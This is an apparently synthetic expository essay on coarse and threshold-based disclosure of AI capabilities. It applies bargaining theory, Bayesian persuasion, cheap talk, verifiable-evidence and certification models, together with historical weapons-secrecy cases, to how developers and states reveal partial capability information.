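# Coarse and threshold-based disclosure of AI capabilities

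## Why a developer or state would reveal only part of what its AI can do

Coarse disclosure of AI capabilities means telling others roughly how capable an AI system is. A developer or state that has measured a system in detail may announce only that its capability is above some threshold or within some range. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and gave no scores.

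The sender is the party that reveals information, and the receiver is the party it wants to convince. A rival is any party that could use the information against the sender. The receiver may also be a rival, as when a government wants its AI programme to be taken seriously by the government it would least like to inform. Political scientists studied this problem long before AI, mostly in relation to weapons. Little published work models coarse disclosure of AI capabilities directly, so most of the theory comes from other settings and applies to AI only under certain conditions.

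### How private knowledge of strength can spoil a bargain

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight, even though fighting costs both sides. Suppose two parties must divide $100. Either can force a fight, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, let p be side A's probability of winning, and let c_A and c_B be the two sides' costs of fighting as shares of the prize. A prefers a deal to fighting if A's share is more than p − c_A, and B prefers it if A's share is less than p + c_B. Fearon calls the interval between these limits the bargaining range. It exists whenever fighting is costly, the prize is divisible and neither side enjoys gambling.

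If each side is sure it would win, each values the fight at $80. Their demands then total $160, so no division of $100 can satisfy both. The demands are still too high if each side puts its chances at 75 percent, because each then holds out for $55, for a total of $110.

The two sides cannot both be right about this, so rational leaders should each suspect that the other has seen something they have not. If they pooled what they knew, they would arrive at a common estimate, and a deal would again be possible. Fearon argues that they do not pool it because a party that gets better terms by looking strong has a motive to exaggerate. In one version of the model, the side facing a demand can first announce anything it likes without penalty. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour on its own, the other side makes the same demand whatever the announcement, as long as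 it does not choose its demands at random. If tough talk led to a smaller demand, everyone would talk tough, and the talk would convey no information. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already written to London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

States have a motive to conceal their strength as well as to exaggerate it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. The two estimates add up to well over 100%. Only the Japanese knew how good their reformed army was and what their far better intelligence service had learnt about Russian weaknesses, and Fearon traces much of the gap to this. Japan would have accepted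 a compromise, and Russia might have offered one if it had known more. But the Russians had no reason to believe a bare statement about Japanese quality. An explanation of how Japan meant to win might have convinced them, but it would also have spoiled the plan. Fearon concedes that nobody had yet worked out the theory of the motive to conceal, and calls its role in such disagreements plausible.

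Later theory suggests that uncertainty about strength makes war harder to avoid than uncertainty about costs does. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) covers every bargaining procedure in which either side may walk away and fight. When states know the odds of victory and are unsure only of each other's costs of fighting, some of these procedures avoid war entirely. When states are unsure of each other's strength and the costs of war are low enough, every procedure leaves some chance of war. This is because a state's strength affects what its opponent can expect to gain from fighting, while its costs do not. Where AI capability affects who would win, uncertainty about it is a form of uncertainty about strength.

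Applying any of this to AI requires assuming that open conflict harms both parties, that capability affects its outcome, and that the parties have something divisible to bargain over. These assumptions are more plausible for two states than for two companies, whose "conflict" may only be a spending race.

Even for two states, information is only one of the two mechanisms in Fearon's account of war. The other is commitment. A state that expects to grow much stronger cannot bind itself to leave its neighbour alone afterwards, so the neighbour may attack now even if both sides agree exactly on their relative strength. A forum essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies both mechanisms to states approaching artificial superintelligence and argues that the commitment problem contributes more to the danger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) accordingly models a signalling problem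 about intent rather than capability. State A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and state B cannot tell whether A would use it to violate B's sovereignty. Proof of A's capability would not ease B's worry and could well increase it. A capability signal can resolve a disagreement about strength, but it cannot solve the commitment problem.

### What proof can hand over

George Keyworth, science adviser to President Reagan, said of secret weapons projects, "There's no deterrence in a black program." Mahnken (2020) quotes him in *Selective Disclosure* but also gives the reasons for secrecy, mainly that an adversary who learns how a weapon works can start developing a countermeasure.

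American stealth aircraft are the best-documented case of revealing a capability while hiding its details. On 22 August 1980 the Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, announced a technology for aircraft that "cannot be successfully intercepted with existing air defense systems", and added that it had worked in demonstrations, according to the transcript in Air Force Magazine's *Pentagon News Conference* (1980). This was a threshold claim, with existing air defences as the threshold. The Pentagon kept the F-117, which used the technology, secret until November 1988, five years after it entered service.

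Brown's critics thought even this disclosure revealed too much. A House subcommittee called the announcement "a serious mistake" that had damaged national security, and accused Brown of making it to help the administration in an election year (*The Christian Science Monitor*, "Conclusion on 'Stealth' disclosure", February 1981). Brown defended the announcement by saying that press leaks had come first, according to a document in the CIA's files. Mahnken partly supports this, noting that *Aviation Week* had reported on the research as early as June 1975.

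It is harder to say how much the rival gained. Soviet spending on air defence rose by 8 percent a year after the F-117's deployment, but press reports, Brown's statement and the aircraft itself all contributed, and nobody can separate their effects. The spending was not clearly a loss to the United States either, since Pentagon strategists wanted Moscow to spend heavily on guarding its own airspace. Knowing that stealth aircraft existed also did not soon give Soviet planners a way to stop them, and in 1985 American intelligence still expected such aircraft to get through Soviet defences for at least another decade.

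States seem to decide case by case whether to reveal a secret capability. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that a state is more likely to signal such a capability when others could duplicate it and when the adversary's ability to counter it is uncertain.

Disclosure is often risky because the evidence a developer or state must produce to back a claim about its AI can reveal sensitive information, including testing methods. Getting a model to show the most it can do, known as elicitation, often requires special techniques. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International* (2025), a proposal about exchanges among government AI safety institutes, warns that sharing these techniques could help people misuse present or future models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that fully disclosing training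 data could also reveal ways of selecting data that competitors would copy.

Evidence can also reveal targets. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that states seldom agree to limit arms because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without threatening the inspected state's security. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a summary of a talk by Vaynman, adds that data gathered to monitor one thing may reveal other capabilities or targets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to large computing clusters. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed under a limit may have to examine chip inventories, network traffic and the workload, and could learn which facilities do national-security work and where a country's bottlenecks are.

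A developer may also withhold information to avoid intensifying a race with its competitors. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) consider models that companies use internally, often to speed up AI research. If a developer publicly revealed that it had shifted a lot of computing power to such work, competitors might feel compelled to accelerate their own internal use. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), had earlier listed openness about capability among the kinds of openness that might tighten the competition.

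### From silence to full results

A sender can disclose everything, nothing, or something in between. Let q be a system's capability level on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose a system has q = 0.83. The table shows what the sender would publish under each form of disclosure, using a threshold of 0.6 and bands 0.2 wide.

| Form of disclosure | What the sender publishes at q = 0.83 | What it keeps back |
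|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | Everything it measured |
| Threshold | "At least 0.6" | The position between 0.6 and 1 |
| Bands | "Between 0.8 and 1" | The position inside the band |
| Exact results above a line | "0.83" | Nothing here; a system under 0.6 would get only "below 0.6" |
| Full results | "0.83", with the same precision at every level | Nothing it measured |

A coarse signal is any message that groups several capability levels together, so a threshold is a coarse signal with two bands. The order in the table is approximate in the middle, because disclosing exact results only above a line gives the receiver more information than bands do about strong systems but less about weak ones.

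States and developers often disclose nothing about AI that governments use. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) finds that both have weak incentives to disclose, because states do not want to publicise where they use AI in diplomacy and security, and developers face commercial and contractual pressure not to reveal failures in those settings. Company safety frameworks often use broad capability bands, such as OpenAI's High and Critical levels. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, calls for more detail. It gives full credit only if a developer states which scores would indicate a dangerous capability, which would indicate its absence, and why it chose those ranges.

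Companies have commercial reasons to disclose some capabilities in more detail than others. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) observes that good evaluation results help to sell models, and that companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities. A strong programming score advertises a model, but a strong score in finding unknown security flaws also signals a danger.

A developer or state can also vary how much detail it discloses to each audience. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) notes that the public includes competitors and suggests narrower audiences for the most detailed disclosures. For models in internal use, Charnock and colleagues recommend giving high-level summaries to everyone and sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties. They would also let a developer tell regulators immediately and the public after a short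 delay. These arrangements work for convincing a regulator, but they don't help a developer or state that needs to convince a rival.

### Level, feasibility and pace

A leak is anything new that a rival learns from a signal and can use against the sender. The message itself can leak information in three ways, apart from anything the supporting evidence reveals.

A rival that knows a system's capability level can judge how far behind it is and how much effort a response would take. Of the possible leaks, coarse disclosure limits this one most directly, because a score reported as "at least 0.6" could fall anywhere in a wide range, while "0.83" gives the exact level.

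Coarse disclosure does little to hide feasibility, the fact that something can be done at all. If nobody outside the sender's laboratory knew that any system could pass a certain threshold, a credible statement that one has passed it reveals this about as fully as a score would, and a rival no longer has to wonder whether trying is worth the money. A rival that already knew learns nothing new about feasibility. Rivals may also misjudge what is feasible and act on the mistake. By Mahnken's account, the Soviet Union built the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile, both very expensive, in response to American high-altitude aircraft programmes, most of which never reached deployment.

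To infer how fast a developer or state is progressing, a rival needs at least two signals, or one signal and some earlier knowledge. Messages that may be harmless alone can therefore reveal the sender's pace through the time between them. Daley warns that a sequence of aggregate computing records could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, especially to a rival that combines them with data on power use, hiring and satellite images. The rival can also store the records and analyse them later with better tools, so the sender has to guess how much harm they might eventually do.

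### Beliefs, commitment and a running example

A signal's effect depends on what the receiver already believes. The receiver's prior is the range of capability levels it thinks possible before the signal, and how likely it thinks each one is. Its posterior is what it believes after ruling out the levels that the signal excludes and reweighing the rest. The same announcement can greatly change one receiver's beliefs and leave another's unchanged if that receiver had already guessed as much.

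Whether the receiver should respond to a disclosure at all depends on two further conditions, commitment and verification, which are easy to confuse. Commitment means that the sender binds itself to a particular test and way of reporting it before knowing the result. Verification means that the receiver can confirm the reported result without relying on the sender's word. A developer that runs ten tests and publishes only the one its model passed may fully verify that pass and still mislead, because it made no commitment about the other nine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state whether they fixed their score ranges before or after running the test, which concerns only commitment. Conversely, a sender may announce its test in advance and then lie about a result that the receiver cannot verify.

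Even a public demonstration with real equipment can exaggerate a capability, as in two cases Mahnken describes. In 1955 the Soviet Air Force flew its few M-4 bombers past spectators in a way that made the fleet look much larger. In 1984 an American interceptor hit a missile in a missile defence test, but the test's directors had lit up the target to make it easier to find.

In a hypothetical example, one state, the sender, has an AI system whose capability q is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The sender knows q, but a rival state does not. The two states disagree on some point, and the rival will concede it only if its estimate of q is at least 0.7. This estimate is the average of the capability levels the rival still thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. The sender wants the concession whatever q is, and wants to reveal as little as possible to get it. If the sender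 stays silent and the rival infers nothing from the silence, the rival's estimate is 0.5 and it does not concede.

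## Persuasion models: what a sender gains from a pass-or-fail test

In the running example, the rival concedes if its estimate reaches 0.7, and a test could raise it that far. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that choosing the test often helps the sender, even though the rival knows the sender chose it in order to win, provided the sender commits to the test and reports whatever the result is.

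### The prosecutor's investigation

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially believe there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order) and must by law report its full result.

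With no investigation, the judge always acquits. An investigation that always uncovers the truth leads to a conviction 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation is less accurate, returning "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so 30 of each get the "guilty" report. A judge who sees that report puts the chance of guilt at exactly 50 percent and convicts. She therefore convicts 60 defendants, knowing that only 30 of them are guilty.

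The judge knows how the investigation works, so the prosecutor has not fooled her. Her beliefs are right on average, since she ends at 0.5 in 60 percent of cases and at 0 in the other 40 percent, which averages to the 0.3 she began with. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction Bayes' rule places on a receiver's posteriors: they must average to the prior. The prosecutor gains because a fully accurate investigation would leave the judge certain of guilt, when she needs only 50 percent to convict. He can therefore include innocent defendants among those the investigation implicates, up to the point where she is just willing to convict.

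### When to publish everything, nothing or a pass mark

The same reasoning works for any sender facing two possible states of the world. Write μ for the receiver's belief (the probability it gives to one of the states), μ₀ for its prior, and v(μ) for what the sender gets when the receiver acts on belief μ. A test splits the prior into posteriors μ₁ and μ₂, which arise with probabilities w and 1 − w. The most the sender can get is

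V(μ₀) = max [w·v(μ₁) + (1 − w)·v(μ₂)], where w·μ₁ + (1 − w)·μ₂ = μ₀.

On a graph, this means drawing v and stretching a string tightly over it. V is the height of the string at the prior, and the best test produces the beliefs at which the string touches v on either side of the prior. Economists call this concavification. For the prosecutor, v is 0 below a belief of 0.5 and 1 from there on. The string rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, so V(μ₀) is 2μ₀ for priors up to 0.5. At the prosecutor's prior of 0.3, V is 0.6.

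How much a sender should disclose depends on the shape of v, the sender's payoff as a function of the receiver's confidence. If v is convex, each gain in confidence is worth more than the last, and full disclosure is best. If v is concave, good news helps the sender less than bad news hurts, and silence is best. If the receiver makes a yes-or-no decision, v jumps at the confidence level where the receiver says yes, and a sender starting below that level does best by giving strong cases and some weaker ones the same result. A developer whose investors pay more for each further gain in capability should therefore publish its scores, while a state that needs one concession from a skeptical rival should look for a threshold and report only whether it passes.

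### The best line in the running example

Suppose the sender chooses how to report before it learns q. If it promises to publish q exactly, the rival concedes only when q is at least 0.7, which happens 30 percent of the time. If it promises to report only whether q is at least a threshold t, the rival's estimate of q after a pass is (1 + t)/2, the midpoint of the remaining levels. With t set at 0.4, that estimate is 0.7, so the rival concedes whenever q is at least 0.4, which happens 60 percent of the time.

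No other kind of report does better than a pass-or-fail test. In *No Extra Signals Needed*, Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni (2026) prove that when all levels from 0 to 1 are equally likely, a message that leaves the receiver with an average estimate of m (at least one half) can be sent with probability at most 2(1 − m). For m = 0.7, that is 60 percent. To pool as many levels as possible while keeping the average at m, the sender must start at the top of the scale and work down, as a threshold does. A sender with several winning messages could merge them into one without lowering the average below 0.7, so the limit applies to their combined probability.

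Stretching a string over the rival's average estimate gives a higher figure than the sender can reach, 0.5/0.7 or about 71 percent. Reaching it would require the losing message to leave the rival with an estimate of exactly 0, and almost no systems are at 0. Kamenica and Gentzkow warn that this method gives only an upper bound when there are more than two states.

Half of the sender's wins come from systems between 0.4 and 0.7, to which the rival would not concede if it knew their capability. Suppose conceding is worth q − 0.7 to the rival, so it gains by conceding to systems above 0.7 and loses by conceding to those below. With the pass mark at 0.4, these gains and losses cancel, and the rival does no better on average than it would without the test.

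A line set this finely fails if the sender even slightly underestimates what the rival requires. If the rival requires an estimate of 0.72, "above 0.4" never wins, and the sender needs a line of 0.44, which wins 56 percent of the time. Raising the line by 0.04 as a precaution lowers the chance of winning from 60 percent to 56, while setting it slightly too low reduces that chance to zero.

### How much doubt a threshold can bear

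So far the rival has believed the report completely. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022), a sender commissions a report from an institution it may be able to influence. With some probability the institution reports as promised, and otherwise the sender chooses the message. The receiver cannot tell which has happened.

In the running example, let x be the probability that the sender controls the report. It then says "above" regardless of q, because it always wants the concession. Honest reports say "above" with probability 1 − t, and controlled ones always do, so the message goes out with total probability 1 − (1 − x)t. The average capability behind it is

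[½ − (1 − x)t²/2] / [1 − (1 − x)t].

Requiring this to be at least 0.7 and rearranging gives

(1 − x)(0.7t − t²/2) ≥ 0.2.

When x = 0, the lowest t that satisfies the condition is 0.4, as before. As x rises, the sender has to raise t so that the true passes are strong enough to offset the false ones.

| Chance x that the sender controls the report | Lowest line that persuades | How often the rival concedes |
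|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 58% |
| 0.10 | 0.49 | 56% |
| 0.15 | 0.56 | 52% |
| 0.184 | 0.70 | 43% |
| Above 0.184 | None | 0% |

As x, the chance that the sender controls the report, rises, the sender loses little until x passes a threshold, and then loses everything. The strictest useful pass line is 0.7, because a higher one would exclude systems that help the average. With that line, an honest report is a pass 30 percent of the time, and those passes average 0.85, which is 0.15 more than the rival requires. Controlled reports average only 0.5, which is 0.2 too little. Honest passes can therefore offset false ones only while (1 − x) × 0.3 × 0.15 is at least 0.2x, which holds up to x ≈ 0.184.

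Lipnowski and colleagues find the same pattern far more generally. Unless the sender could get its best outcome by revealing the truth, there are some priors and some level of credibility at which a tiny further loss of credibility causes a sudden drop in its payoff. Such drops seldom occur right next to full credibility. A developer or state can thus tolerate slight suspicion about its tests but may lose everything if suspicion is moderate. The payoff depends on the rival's belief about x, so even a sender whose tests are perfectly honest gains nothing if the rival puts x at 0.2.

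Weaker credibility can also help the receiver. In their main example, a head of state commissions a central bank report to attract investment, and a firm chooses between investing 0, 1 or 2. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if it puts the chance of a good economy at 75 percent or more, 0 if it puts it below 25 percent, and 1 otherwise. If the bank is fully credible, the leader commissions a vague report that brings average investment of 1.5 and leaves the firm no better off than with no report. If the bank has only a two-in-three chance of being independent, the leader has to commission a report that reveals the truth whenever it is. Average investment falls to 1.33, and the firm's expected profit rises from 0.25 to 0.33. If the chance is any lower, no report can persuade the firm to invest 2, and investment falls to 1. The rival in the running example never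 benefits this way, because it has only two responses and the sender always picks the line that leaves it indifferent between them.

### Claims with nothing behind them

At x = 1 the sender writes every report itself. Economists call messages that are free to send and impossible to check cheap talk, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of it in 1982. In the running example cheap talk achieves nothing, because senders at every capability level would send any message that won the concession. Tough talk fails in Fearon's model for the same reason.

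Cheap talk can work when the two sides' interests overlap. Suppose a receiver wants to match its response to q, and the sender wants the response to be 0.1 higher than q. The sender can then credibly say whether q is above or below 0.3, which leads the receiver to estimate q at 0.65 or 0.15. A sender at exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so senders above 0.3 prefer the high message and those below it prefer the low one. The message has to be coarse because the receiver wouldn't believe an exact level, which the sender would overstate a little. If the sender wants the response to be too high by 0.25 or more, it can't credibly convey any information about q. Allies planning a joint defence might have enough shared interest for cheap talk to work, but a sender that wants a concession at every value of q does not.

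### Proof in place of a promise

The sender in the running example already knows q, so it can't commit to a test before learning the result, but it may still have evidence. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) study a sender that knows the truth and can prove any true statement about it, however vague. They find that such a sender can do as well as one that committed in advance if the receiver has two possible responses and the scale is continuous.

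In the running example, every sender with q of at least 0.4 proves only that q is at least 0.4. The rival then estimates q at 0.7 and concedes. Senders below 0.4 would like to make the same claim but cannot prove it. If a sender proves something unexpected, such as "at least 0.3", the rival assumes q is the lowest value consistent with the proof and refuses to concede. No sender can gain by deviating, so the rival concedes 60 percent of the time without any commitment by the sender. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no form of communication can do better for the sender than commitment, so 60 percent is also the most that evidence could achieve.

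However, the rival might take "at least 0.4" to mean exactly 0.4. It would then concede only to proof that q is at least 0.7, and the sender would be back to 30 percent. This is also an equilibrium. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) covers this kind of game and finds that the worst equilibrium for the sender always leaves it exactly as well off as full disclosure. Evidence therefore makes the 60 percent possible, but only if the rival reads a vague proof as a routine announcement rather than a sign that q is barely over the threshold. A published framework that fixes the thresholds beforehand could help with this, even if it isn't binding.

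In the prosecutor's case, evidence cannot replace commitment. His best investigation randomly reports some innocent defendants as guilty and the others as innocent. If he could choose afterwards what to prove, he would pick the report that leads to conviction for every innocent defendant, and the judge would stop convicting. This problem arises because there are only two states, so he can pool part of one with the other only by chance. On a finer scale, the sender can pool whole levels. Titova and Zhang show that when the receiver has two possible responses, using evidence instead of commitment lowers the sender's chance of success by no more than the prior probability of the level at the cutoff. On a scale of ten equally likely levels, that is at most ten percentage points.

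*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) shows more broadly that if a sender never gains by revealing everything, voluntary disclosure of evidence can produce almost any outcome that commitment could, including bad ones. One example is a negotiator who can veto a proposal. If the proposer learns exactly what the negotiator will accept, it offers just that and keeps the rest. A state facing a rival's demands, as in Fearon's model, is in a similar position if it reveals exactly how much it would give up to avoid a fight. The result does not cover the running example, because a sender with q above 0.7 gains by revealing q to a rival that would otherwise refuse.

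Another route requires neither a binding promise to publish nor a sender that knows q in advance. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that if the receiver knows which test the sender ran and can verify any published result, the sender can be allowed to hide results without changing the outcome, because the receiver treats silence as bad news (the unraveling argument). An AI developer could therefore keep the right to withhold a failed test, as long as everyone knew that the test had taken place.

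### Tests that nobody else knows about

That condition is hard to meet when a developer can run further tests in private. Drug companies have the same problem because they register some trials in advance but can run others after approval. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) cites a count of 4,209 trials whose sponsors owed results to the American regulator in 2018 and 2019. Only 41 percent of those trials met the one-year deadline. In the paper's model, the sender publicly runs one test, then may secretly run more and publish whichever results it likes. The receiver does not know how many extra tests the sender could run.

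If the receiver knew how many extra tests the sender could run, secrecy would do no harm. A sender able to run five could run five meaningless ones and publish them all, proving that it had hidden nothing. When the number is uncertain, secrecy can do harm only if a sender that already has its planned result could still gain from a lucky extra one. With a pass-or-fail test in a two-response case, it could not. After a pass, the judge already convicts, so the prosecutor has nothing more to gain. After a fail, the judge is certain of innocence, so no further evidence can change her mind. The same reasoning applies to the line at 0.4 in the running example.

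This result can fail when the rival has a third possible response. Suppose a system is either weak or strong, with a 20 percent chance of being strong. The rival makes a partial concession, worth 2 to the sender, if it thinks the system is at least one-third likely to be strong, and a full concession, worth 3, if it thinks this is at least two-thirds likely. Otherwise it concedes nothing, which is worth 0. The best test the sender can commit to has a 60 percent chance of raising the rival's belief to exactly one-third, for an average payoff of 1.2. Full disclosure gives an average payoff of 0.6.

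Now suppose there is an even chance that the sender can run one more test in secret. If the first result leaves the rival with a one-third belief that the system is strong, a sender with a spare test would run a decisive one and publish it only if it proved the system strong. The rival expects this, so if it sees only the first result, it suspects a hidden failure, its belief drops below one-third, and it concedes nothing. By Dai and colleagues' formula, the sender's best remaining equilibrium gives it a payoff of 1.05, which means it loses a quarter of commitment's advantage over full disclosure. In extreme cases of their model, nearly all of that advantage disappears. Dai and colleagues showed in an earlier version that the main results are the same if the sender knows its testing capacity before choosing the first test.

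Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, reach a more hopeful conclusion from a similar model in which all the tests are private. The sender repeats one test as often as it can and publishes the best result, and the receiver allows for this. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer needs to be 75 percent sure that it is good. A seller known to have one test would design it to pass every good product and a third of the bad ones. If the number of tests the seller can run follows a geometric distribution with a mean of two, the test can pass only a fifth of the bad ones. A pass on a single run would then mean an 83 percent chance that the product is good, but the buyer lowers this to 75 percent because the seller may have tried several times. The seller makes the sale as often as it would with full commitment.

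The papers' results differ because they make different assumptions about what a receiver can believe after seeing something unexpected. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, a receiver shown unexpected proof that the system is strong may still treat it as weak, which deters the sender from running the decisive extra test. Dai and colleagues rule out such beliefs. In their November 2026 revision, Arieli and Stewart also consider receivers whose beliefs must be consistent with the evidence. Their condition for full success then matches the one Dai and colleagues use, provided the sender's aims do not depend on the truth. The stricter assumption seems right for AI, since a rival that sees a system carry out an attack can hardly keep believing the system is incapable of it.

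Hidden repeats do not matter if a test measures q without error, because every repeat gives the same result. But results depend on elicitation, and a developer may try many prompts and tools before a system passes. A rival should then expect the published result to be the best of several, so the developer must either set a harder test or account for every attempt.

### Choosing several lines

Developers' safety frameworks usually have more than one threshold. *Coarse Information Design* (Lyu, Suen and Zhang, 2023) examines where to put the thresholds when a sender may use only a fixed number of labels. In its main case, the sender's payoff is convex, so the sender would publish everything if it could. The paper proves that the sender's best labels are consecutive bands of capability. The receiver's estimate for each band is the average capability within it. The threshold between two neighboring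 bands is an average of the levels between their two estimates, weighted by how sharply the sender's payoff curves at each level.

If all levels are equally likely and the payoff curves evenly, the best bands have equal widths, so a single line belongs at 0.5. If the payoff grows with the cube of the receiver's estimate, it curves more sharply near the top, and the best single line is at about 0.58. In general, the bands should be narrow where systems are most likely to fall and where a better estimate is worth most. Lyu and colleagues also show that when higher capability levels become relatively more likely throughout the scale, every line should move up. A developer that keeps its lines fixed as its models improve will put more and more models under the same top label.

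Bands are not always the sender's best option. Titova and Zhang discuss an example in which all levels are equally likely and the receiver has three responses, worth 0, 1 and 3 to the sender. The receiver moves to the next response when its estimate of the level reaches one-third, and again at two-thirds. The best report gives its top message to every system above 0.44 and also to weak ones between 0.17 and 0.23, for an average payoff of 2.08. The best report made of consecutive bands has a single cutoff, at one-third. Its average payoff is 2, which is 4 percent lower, but people can understand its message.

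The loss can be larger in theory. *No Extra Signals Needed* completes work begun in *Explainable Information Design* (2025) on how much a sender loses by keeping to consecutive bands. When all levels are equally likely, a sender using a single cutoff can always get at least half of what the best two-message report would give it. With three or more bands, the share is at least two-thirds. The sender can lose the full third if it benefits only when the receiver's estimate is exactly one-third or exactly two-thirds. That would be an odd goal for a sender making a claim about capability, because a higher estimate usually either helps across the whole range or hurts across it.

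All these results concern a single scale. *Bins* (2026) points out that using one dimension leaves out much of the geometry, because every sensible grouping on a line is a set of intervals, and splitting them only gives more intervals. A system that is strong at hacking and weak at biology has no single position on a line, so an overall ranking of High or Critical depends on how the framework weighs one ability against the other.

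Adding more labels may not give the receiver more information. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2024) gives an example in which an advertiser faces customers whose tastes match its product strongly, weakly or not at all. With three messages, the advertiser gets a click or a purchase 52.5 percent of the time, using messages that leave customers only just willing to respond. With two, it must use a single, more precise message for both kinds of match, and its success rate falls to 37 percent, but customers are better off. The result depends on how much customers gain from the extra precision, but it suggests that regulators choosing how many capability labels to use should not assume that adding one will help the public.

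### When the receiver can check for itself

The rival in the running example might be able to find out q on its own, for instance by spying. Suppose checking lowers its payoff by k, in the same units as its gain of q − 0.7 from conceding. After hearing "above 0.4", the rival would gain 0.075 on average from checking, before subtracting k, because it could avoid conceding to systems below 0.7. If k is less than 0.075, it checks every time and the sender wins only 30 percent of the time. The sender does better to raise the line until checking is no longer worthwhile, and the smaller k is, the higher the line has to be. At k = 0.05 the line rises to 0.47 and the sender wins 53 percent of the time. At k = 0.01 it rises to 0.61 and the sender wins 39 percent of the time.

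In earlier work by Matysková and Montes, a sender facing a single receiver may reveal more to deter it from investigating. Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, argue that a mass audience reverses this effect. In their model, many people hear a public message and each decides whether to make the effort to learn the truth. The sender commits to a reporting policy but cannot lie about anything checkable. Lukyanov and Safaryan conclude that as fact-checking gets easier, the sender's best public message becomes coarser, because bold claims invite scrutiny.

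The argument has a gap. In the model, people gain most from checking when the public message leaves them most uncertain, so vague messages draw more scrutiny than bold ones. Also, in the case Lukyanov and Safaryan work through, where checking costs are uniformly distributed across the audience, their formula for the sender's payoff is convex in the public's belief. By Kamenica and Gentzkow's rule, such a sender would prefer full disclosure, so any coarsening would have to come from the ban on lying, not from the curvature they attribute it to. A developer addressing the public may well become vaguer as outside testing improves, but for a state facing one rival, a higher threshold is the better-founded prediction.

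## Certification models: why outside examiners report pass or fail

A sender whose own tests others don't believe can go to an outside examiner, which economists call a certifier. The certifier measures quality, often on a fine scale, and decides how much of the result to publish. Many certifiers report only that a sender passed. This is puzzling because strong senders should insist on exact figures, and the others should then have to disclose theirs too.

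### Why silence should collapse, and why it often doesn't

Suppose the sender's payoff equals the receiver's estimate of q, so every increase helps, and the sender can prove q for free. As in the running example, q is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If every sender stayed silent, the receiver's estimate would be 0.5, so senders with q above 0.5 would gain by disclosing. Once they disclose, the estimate for those who stay silent falls to 0.25, so senders with q between 0.25 and 0.5 disclose too. This continues until only the sender with the lowest possible q has nothing to gain by disclosing.

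Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described unraveling in 1981. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom considered a salesman who may be vague but may not lie. The buyer assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable information, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom's result requires that communication cost nothing and that the buyer be able to detect withholding.

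If proof is costly, unraveling stops before every developer discloses. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) calculate where it stops when all levels from 0 to 1 are equally likely. If only developers with systems above x pay a cost c to prove their level, observers estimate the silent ones at x/2, the average level below x. A developer with a system at exactly x gets x − c by paying and x/2 by staying silent. These are equal when x = 2c. At a cost of 0.1, developers with systems below 0.2 stay silent, and at a cost of 0.5, all developers do.

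Unraveling also stops early if the receiver doubts that the sender has a result at all. Ronald Dye modelled this case in 1985. With probability r the sender has proof of q, and otherwise it has nothing to show. A sender with a poor result can then pretend to have none. The lowest level worth disclosing, x, equals the receiver's estimate after silence:

x = [(1 − r)/2 + r·x²/2] / [(1 − r) + r·x].

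A sender who has a result 90 percent of the time withholds it if the system scores below 0.24, but if the sender has one only half the time, that threshold rises to 0.41. Silence from a developer that publishes test results with every release is informative because everyone knows it tests. A rival can conclude much less from the silence of a secret state programme.

### An examiner that sells certificates

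The unraveling argument applies to senders who already hold proof. A certifier that controls the proof can prevent unraveling and may profit from doing so. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) finds that in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

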